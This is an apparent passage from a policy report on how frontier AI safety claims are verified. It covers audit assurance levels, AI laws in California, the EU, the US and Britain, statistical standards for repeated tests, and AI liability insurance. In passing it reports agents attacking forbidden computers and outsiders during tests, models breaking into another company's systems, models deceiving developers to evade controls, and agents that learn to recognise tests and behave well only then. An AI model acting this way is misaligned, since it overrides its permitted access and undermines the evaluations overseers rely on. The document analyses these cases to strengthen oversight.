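A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. Letting a second assessor see the full evidence under the same confidentiality terms as METR would partly address the verification problem without publishing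 anything.

### Grading what an audit has established

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The proposal came from Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, and contributors at many other organisations.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system.
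- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also assesses risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. By these descriptions, Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, while METR's work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2. Neither exercise could rule out deception. Contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped with the proposal, so some of the likely auditors contributed to the scale that would be used to grade their work. The proposal also calls for a separate body to oversee the auditors, modelled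 on the US board that oversees auditors of public companies.

The levels measure how thoroughly an auditor has checked the company, which is only part of what a safety case needs. Even if an AAL-4 audit confirmed that an agent had passed every test, the agent might still behave well only when tested, and checking the company's honesty would not settle that.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a related objection to the enthusiasm for auditing. Accountants have agreed on rules for deciding whether accounts are fair, but AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants more of the evidence in public, where many researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Under Anthropic's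 approach, a few evaluators see the evidence and everyone else gets their conclusions. Confidential audits work better for factual questions, such as whether a monitor was switched on, than for questions on which experts would disagree given the same data.

### Few assessors, late reports and new risks

METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its frontier risk report covered Google and Meta as well. If its methods miss a danger, that danger could go unnoticed at several companies. More assessors would help only if they had the necessary skills and used different methods. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

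Even assessors with deep access have so far reported too late to block a deployment. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research covered models as they stood on 15 July but came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later, when the company already had newer models. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and that lighter checks run continuously between full audits. To stop a dangerous deployment, an assessor would also need to deliver at least a provisional conclusion before the developer decides whether to deploy.

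Every outside assessor is another possible route to confidential models and information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It also limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames for them. This reduces leaks but leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake in the assessment.

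The tests can cause harm too, as AISI found when its agents acted against real people. By the end of August, METR's initial scan of its own evaluations had found no agent hacking outsiders. An assessor who runs a model without its safeguards needs containment as strong as the developer's. Working on the developer's premises avoids sending the model elsewhere, but the assessor then depends on the developer's computers and the accuracy of their logs.

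## How regulators and standards bodies decide what must be shown

People who want governments to "require safety testing" may have any of four powers in mind. A government can require a developer to disclose what it knows, require a test, set the passing mark, or stop a deployment.

For the coding agent from earlier sections, a disclosure law would require the company to publish its safety case or send it to an official. A testing law would require the company to stage attacks on the access controls or let a government laboratory do so. If officials also set the passing mark, they would decide whether one successful attack in 60 was acceptable. If the company wanted to deploy the agent regardless, officials could stop it only if the law gave them that power.

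British nuclear inspectors can use all four powers on a nuclear plant, while most of the AI law in force in December 2026 gives officials only the first.

### Disclosure laws in American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models their own staff are using.

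The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that has these duties. But no official can block a model's release or reject a framework for being too weak, so a developer that promised little and kept its promise would be obeying the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the reasoning behind the law. Officials may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for lawmakers to consider. Ziosi and colleagues call the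 law a critical first step that should not be the last. California still has to settle which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort through incident reports.

The definition of an incident determines which rogue behaviour developers must report. They must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. They might not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers during a hacking exercise without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. Several of the cases in the summer of 2026 looked much like this.

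SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### The European Union can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

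A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report, normally before release, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

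The developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge them, but neither the Act nor the code contains a figure that an agent must meet.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on sale before the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

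This is the strongest power over frontier models in the laws described here, but developers don't need permission to release a model. The Commission could order a company to stop selling an agent, but that wouldn't bring back a copy that had escaped or weights the public had already downloaded.

China checks generative AI services before release. A company generally has to register a service before offering it to the public, and official guidance from 2024 includes numerical pass marks. For example, at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. This suggests that officials can set a pass mark when they know what they want to measure. But the marks mostly concern forbidden content, so a service could pass without anyone having examined whether it would resist being shut down.

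### The American government's voluntary test

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first "trusted partners" receive the model. These partners include companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily. A testing framework, also voluntary, followed in August.

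The threshold identifies models that are good enough at hacking for the government to want an early look, but it doesn't establish whether a model is safe. Those models could still go on sale after the 30 days, and a model prone to exceeding its instructions could fall below the threshold.

The director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the officials whose work they were checking.

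The US government's civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. CAISI develops voluntary standards and tests models by agreement with their developers, concentrating on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It can't demand access to a model or block a release. Congress has not written CAISI into law, so its position is also insecure. A Senate bill, S 3952, would do so, but its testing standards would still be voluntary.

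### Bills in Congress and proposals from companies

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require outside audits. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would also require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with all requirements varying by the developer's size. The bill would cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, so most of its rules would not apply to small firms.

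The federal bill's sponsors want uniform national standards to replace the patchwork of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A federal audit requirement would be stronger than SB 53 in one respect, but the country could be worse off overall if the new law eliminated the reports on internal use that California requires.

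OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and verification is truly independent. Germer is right about records, because an auditor who arrives months after an incident can't reconstruct what an agent did if nobody saved the logs.

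None of the 11 AI bills that congressional committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a more demanding plan on 7 October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would write standards covering, among other things, loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. Government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. An aide suggested dividing the work by expertise, with security agencies testing whether models can help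 with weapons and outside groups testing whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell hasn't yet decided how to enforce the plan. Civil or criminal penalties are possible, but a company might pay a fine and carry on.

Other plans would rely on private bodies. California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have the state license independent organisations to certify AI models, and would give some legal protection to developers whose models were certified. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers. Leading developers have held talks about the idea.

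FINRA is private, but much of its power comes from the law. Most brokers have to join, a federal agency approves its rules, and FINRA can fine or expel members. An AI body founded by developers alone could write good tests, but a company that disliked a result could leave. Rivals who agreed on when to release their products might also violate competition law, which is another reason to involve the government.

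In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft argues that government testing should be mandatory before the release of models at the "true frontier", and that scrutiny should increase with risk. It also wants legislation to give governments powers before they need them. Officials would begin by asking for more information or testing and could go on to restrict deployment or access to computing power. It is unusual for a company that develops and sells AI to ask for this. Microsoft has not yet said what result would count as a pass.

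The table compares the main laws and proposals. For the FRONTIER Act it follows the sponsors' summary.

| Regime | Disclosure | Test | Passing mark | Stopping deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Required | The developer's own, under its published framework | Set by the developer | No power |
| EU AI Act and safety code | Required, mostly to the AI Office | Required, and the Commission can run its own | Proposed by the developer, open to challenge | Restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |
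| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Voluntary hacking test | Secret threshold for early government access | No power |
| Britain | Voluntary | Voluntary, through AISI | None | No power specific to frontier AI |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Required | Independent audits and risk assessments | None described | None described |
| Cantwell's framework | Required | Required and continuous | NIST standards | Undecided |
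| Microsoft's proposal | Required for critical incidents | Government test before release | Government standards | Restrictions that increase with risk |

The biggest gap is that nobody in the American or European systems has decided how often an agent may misbehave and still be released, even where its developer must test it. *Affirmative safety*, discussed in the section on risk levels, proposes that regulators set this limit, but no legislature has given them that job for loss of control.

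### The dispute in Britain

Britain has one of the best-known government institutes for testing AI, but no law requires anyone to use it. Pressure to change this grew after the Hugging Face incident. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, sent the government a letter headed *AI safety and ARIA governance*, asking whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" that could regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

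The most detailed challenge came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It opened its inquiry in October by hearing from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its members come from three parties. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as HC 689, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

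1. Nobody has defined the harms and risk levels that count as acceptable.
2. The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal use are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment.
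8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

It is sensible to define acceptable risk first. If ministers required evidence before release without doing so, each developer would decide for itself what the evidence had to show. The committee insists that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society should accept. It also points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, and nobody is obliged to act if it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe.

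The committee doubts that any single law would be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, also supported outside testing. She said that independent researchers should be able to examine advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she contrasted more than £2 trillion of annual worldwide spending on AI with AISI's £80 million. The comparison, about £25,000 to £1, is crude because most of the £2 trillion has nothing to do with dangerous models, but it gives an idea of how hard it would be for AISI to test everything.

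Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory testing the next day. He told the BBC that a legal requirement could backfire if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He thought no country could pass such a law alone, since much of the AI race was between the United States and China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he also defended the present system, in which existing regulators oversee AI in their own industries.

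That system has an obvious gap. A medicines regulator can assess an AI system used for diagnosis, but an agent that copies itself out of a data centre doesn't fall under any one industry's regulator.

Reynolds is right that Parliament can't control how an American company trains its models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Requiring tests for models sold there would be more modest than controlling how they are trained, but it is unclear whether developers would accept those terms or leave.

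Suppose a developer earns £1 billion a year in Britain and a mandatory test delays each new model by two weeks. Each delay would cost the developer about £38 million if it earned nothing in that time, and less in practice because customers would keep paying for the older model. Leaving Britain would cost it the whole £1 billion a year. Developers therefore seem unlikely to leave permanently if the test is quick and predictable. They might well release models later in Britain than elsewhere, which could hurt British companies that needed a new model to defend against attackers who already had it.

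Most leading AI developers signed the EU's safety code and still sell there, although Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Britain would have less bargaining power with developers because it is a smaller market.

Constantin also mentions officials' fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models. This is a better argument than the one about sales. A British law could reach models sold in Britain but would have trouble reaching a model that an American company used only internally. AISI relies on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models, and a hostile regulator might damage that goodwill.

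However, relying on goodwill has failed once, when AISI lost access in September even though Britain had passed no law. Ministers could reduce the danger by giving enforcement to a separate body and keeping AISI as a research institute. They could also require developers to notify the government before a release in Britain, which would be a very small burden.

The British government prefers an international agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has not ruled out domestic protections before the talks finish. Domestic law and an agreement could support each other, since a country that already requires a test can offer its partners a specific proposal.

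### How a shared test becomes a standard

Before a country accepts a test result from abroad, it has to know that its own laboratories would have got much the same one. Engineers usually establish this by agreeing on a common protocol, repeating the test in several laboratories, choosing a passing mark and revising the test as it becomes outdated.

If several institutes want to measure how often an agent attacks a forbidden computer when its assigned task is impossible, they need a protocol that fixes the model version, instructions, tools and time limit. They also have to agree whether merely scanning the computer counts as an attack, and whether a person or another model decides. Instructions can matter a great deal, as AISI found when clearer wording about internet access stopped nearly all of Astra's attacks on forbidden targets.

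Next, five laboratories each run the test 400 times. Four report misbehaviour in 4 to 6 per cent of runs, and the fifth reports 12 per cent. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

Chance alone would put about 95 per cent of laboratories' results between roughly 3 and 7 per cent. It can easily explain the differences among the first four laboratories, but not the fifth's result of 12 per cent. The fifth laboratory may have used a different tool or a stricter judge, and the protocol isn't ready until somebody finds out why its result was higher.

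The passing mark must also allow for chance. Suppose governments require agents to misbehave in fewer than 5 per cent of runs. If they pass any agent with 20 or fewer failures in 400 runs, an agent with a true failure rate of 5 per cent will pass more than half the time. If they allow only 12 failures, that agent will pass less than 1 time in 20, while an agent with a true rate of 2 per cent will still pass about 94 per cent of the time. The rules must also limit repeat attempts. With three tries at the 12-failure limit, the agent with the 5 per cent rate would have about a 10 per cent chance of passing at least once.

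Governments have started this process. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first joint exercise tested one of Meta's models on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. By July 2025 members were testing agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They learned that small differences in set-up, such as the number of attempts an agent gets, can change the results.

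The network has therefore worked on protocols and repeated trials, but its exercises have not produced an agreed passing mark for loss of control. Setting one would be harder, because members would have to agree on acceptable risk as well as measurement. Even without a passing mark, they can spare developers from repeating the same test in every market. Microsoft proposes that countries recognise each other's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent.

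Official standards already exist for company procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can pay an auditor to certify that it meets them. The certificate shows that the company has a process for assessing risk, but it gives very little evidence about whether a particular agent is safe. A regulator should therefore not accept it in place of a safety case.

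### Rules that age, and firms that write them

Critics of AI regulation often argue that technical rules become outdated before they take effect. The EU's code took about ten months to write. Anthropic has recently released a new model every seven weeks, so a standard that took as long to write could be six models behind when it appeared. A threshold based on computing power can become outdated just as quickly if developers find ways to build more capable models with less computing power.

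Lawmakers can avoid much of this by defining the harm and the duty in the law and leaving the test to a body that can change it. SB 53, for instance, requires a state department to recommend updates to its main definitions every year. A law could name no test and still require evidence that an agent won't escape its developer's control. But officials whom the public can't vote out would then set the passing mark, which is the most important decision. Legislators could instead set the tolerated level of risk themselves and let specialists decide how to measure it.

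Regulatory capture is a more serious objection. Most experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies benefit from rules they already meet. Large firms may also welcome expensive tests because smaller rivals will struggle to pay for them. Relying on a company to help oversee itself can go very badly. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes.

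Close ties are already common in AI policy. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California office that receives SB 53 reports. This doesn't make the guide's advice wrong, and an office with no specialists would provide poor oversight. In Britain, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, which funds the Safeguarded AI programme.

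The best protection is to let companies contribute knowledge but not decide the result. Their engineers can explain how a monitor works or why a proposed test is easy to cheat. A public body should choose the passing mark, publish its reasons where that is safe, and appoint someone else to run the test. The NSA's double role under the executive order shows that a government can fail to separate these roles even without industry influence.

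Developers may also train their models to pass the tests. If a standard included 100 published scenarios, a developer could train an agent to behave perfectly in all of them while teaching it little about how to behave elsewhere. The agent might also learn to recognise the official test. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls. Researchers found the problem by measuring emissions while driving, and American regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU later added a road test to its rules for new cars.

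AI regulators could copy both parts of that remedy. They could keep some scenarios secret, replace them regularly and compare the results with those from the published set. If an agent misbehaved in 1 per cent of the published scenarios and 15 per cent of equally difficult secret ones, the gap would be good evidence that it had learned the test. Regulators could also require developers to keep records of what agents do in real use and let inspectors draw their own samples. Secret scenarios won't expose an agent that recognises every test, so the records from real use matter more as models improve. Because those records exist only once the agent is in use, a regulator would do better to approve a small, closely watched deployment first and require a new safety case before the developer expands it.

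## What insurers can add, and what they cannot price

An insurer that accepts a weak safety case may have to pay for the resulting losses, so it has its own reason to check the evidence. It can inspect the client, make cover conditional on safeguards, charge riskier clients more or refuse cover. For the coding agent in earlier sections, an insurer might ask to watch a shutdown drill at night, require complete logs and raise the premium if staff gave the agent an open internet connection.

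Insurance can also make clients careless, because somebody else will pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making clients pay the first part of any loss and by monitoring their behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them. They were safer than average to begin with, and became 30 per cent safer under monitoring. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents.

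Companies buy liability insurance because courts can make them pay for harm they cause, but a court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $70 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk. The safeguard would be worth buying if the law made the developer insure the full amount and the insurer cut the annual premium by more than $70 million once the safeguard was in place.

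### What boiler insurers could and could not find

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people. The next year, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves, and set the pressure at which a client could run the boiler. Owners who ignored the inspectors could lose their insurance.

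Boiler inspectors could not reliably see cracks hidden in riveted seams. Investigators blamed one for a 1905 boiler explosion that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The state then introduced compulsory rules for boilers, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code that limited the use of such seams. An agent that behaves well only when tested has a similarly hidden flaw, but nobody yet knows which design change would remove it.

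Insurance against computer attacks has a mixed record. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* presents it as a model for AI, because insurers question clients about their safeguards and charge less for good ones. But Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that these insurers also hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information. Hiding information would be a serious problem for safety cases, which are useful only if developers write down the weaknesses they know about. Trout's remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not anyone proves it was careless. The developer would then gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

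### Exclusions and small policies

Insurers have so far responded to AI mainly by refusing to cover it. Gregory Allen describes this response in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. More than 60 American insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. By April, regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests.

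The companies filing exclusions include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax Financial. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Berkley's wording bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a claimant mentions AI in a lawsuit. In July the organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

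Many existing policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 study led by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents may lie in such conventional policies, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC has products to sell, so the exact figure deserves caution. But insurers with no such product are also rushing to exclude AI, which suggests they take the exposure seriously.

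Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI. AIUC insures agents for up to $50 million per client. Armilla covers poor performance, made-up answers and breaches of regulations for up to $25 million. Munich Re pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Developers can buy more cover, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. OpenAI's standard contract limits what a business customer can recover to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models did and $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote.

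Allen makes four proposals:

1. NIST would run a database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as American pilots report near misses, and a law would make them report severe ones.
2. State and federal officials would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and map the gaps in cover. They would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
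3. Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, available only after developers and insurers had paid large sums themselves.
4. Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and would speed up work on the standards they check against.

He would start with the database because it is cheap and the other proposals need its data. The database should help insurers price ordinary mistakes, such as an agent approving a false invoice, but it would help much less with a catastrophe that has never happened.

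The licensing proposal comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that also funded Allen's paper. Connecticut plans to license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Developers could still look for a lenient verifier among those licensed. The licensing authority could prevent that by assigning a verifier to each developer, as researchers did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

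### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is an early attempt to link a standard for AI agents to insurance. AIUC plans to combine the standard with independent audits and liability cover (Fortune, 2025). The auditors try to make an agent fail, invent facts, leak data or act dangerously. LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC, says the standard has six principles and the audit covers the client's policies, controls and technical safeguards. Every quarter, the agent also faces thousands of simulated attacks. These include jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safeguards, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the agent reads.

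ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reported 5,835 tests across 14 categories of risk, or about 417 per category if they were spread evenly. Even with no failures, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of about 0.7 per cent on the failure rate in each category. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 calls a day would have about 700 failures of each kind a day. An insurer might accept that rate for mistaken refunds but not for catastrophes.

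AIUC writes the standard and insures the agents that pass, and LRQA sells related assessments, so neither is a neutral judge of the standard's value. Zack Korman argues that combining AIUC's roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if certified agents failed. That gives AIUC an incentive to set a demanding standard, but its loss is capped at the policy limit, however much harm an agent does. Customers also need to check which agent, tools, model version and data the audit covered.

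### The price of a rare catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is the cost multiplied by the probability, or $10 million a year. An insurer would start from that figure and add its expenses, a profit and a margin for uncertainty.

Testing can't establish such a small probability, so suppose it could be from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The expected loss then ranges from $100,000 to $1 billion a year. An insurer that gave equal weight to 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 would get an average of $337 million, with 99 per cent of it coming from the highest estimate. The premium would depend almost entirely on how much weight the insurer gave the most pessimistic expert.

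Even if everyone agreed that the chance of a $100 billion loss was 1 in 10,000 a year, premiums equal to the expected loss, $10 million a year, would take 10,000 years to cover it. Investors would have to keep the rest of the money available, and if they charged 2 per cent a year, that would cost about $2 billion annually, or 200 times the expected loss. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, a fifth of the loss in this example.

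Insurers normally need far less capital than the sum of their policies because their clients have accidents at different times. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 in 100 annual chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, costing $100 million. The chance of more than 20 claims is below 1 in 500, so $200 million would nearly always be enough. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single fault hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money on hand. Allen quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford for one AI provider's mistake to become 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

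Insurers have sometimes judged rare risks better than governments. Trout describes a 1981 analysis of American nuclear premiums, which implied one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years. The official estimate was one in every 20,000, and later accident data fitted the insurers' figure better. But the analysis came two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have been reacting to it. Insurers also charge extra when they are unsure, so a premium implies a higher risk than they actually estimate.

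Insurers do worse with risks they haven't considered. Life insurers had models of pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. AI Frontiers suggests borrowing an exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme, which makes insurers estimate each year what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. For AI, this could show how many clients depend on one model and how much they would claim if it failed, but not how likely it is to fail.

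### Copying the nuclear scheme

In the 1950s American power companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors without insurance, and insurers would not offer enough. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for an accident and required operators to carry insurance. Insurers pooled their money to provide the first $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Since 1975 all operators have also had to contribute after a major accident at any operator's plant. Private insurance and these contributions would now provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay anything beyond that.

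The insurers' pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find. That did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Afterwards the operators created their own inspection body and their own insurer, which covers only companies that belong to the inspection body. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers owned by their clients are better at improving safety. The evidence is suggestive, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody can credit the improvement to insurance alone.

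*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for leading AI developers. They would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic events and some near misses, and would have to insure against that liability. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Trout's 2025 paper adds that each developer should carry at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurer it owned alone, because that insurer would be unlikely to challenge its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so he wants developers to form a jointly owned insurer. If they didn't, the government would force the insurance industry to create a pool.

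A $2 billion policy would pay for only 2 per cent of a $100 billion catastrophe. The insurer would still want to prevent the catastrophe because it would lose the full $2 billion, and Trout mainly hopes to create that incentive.

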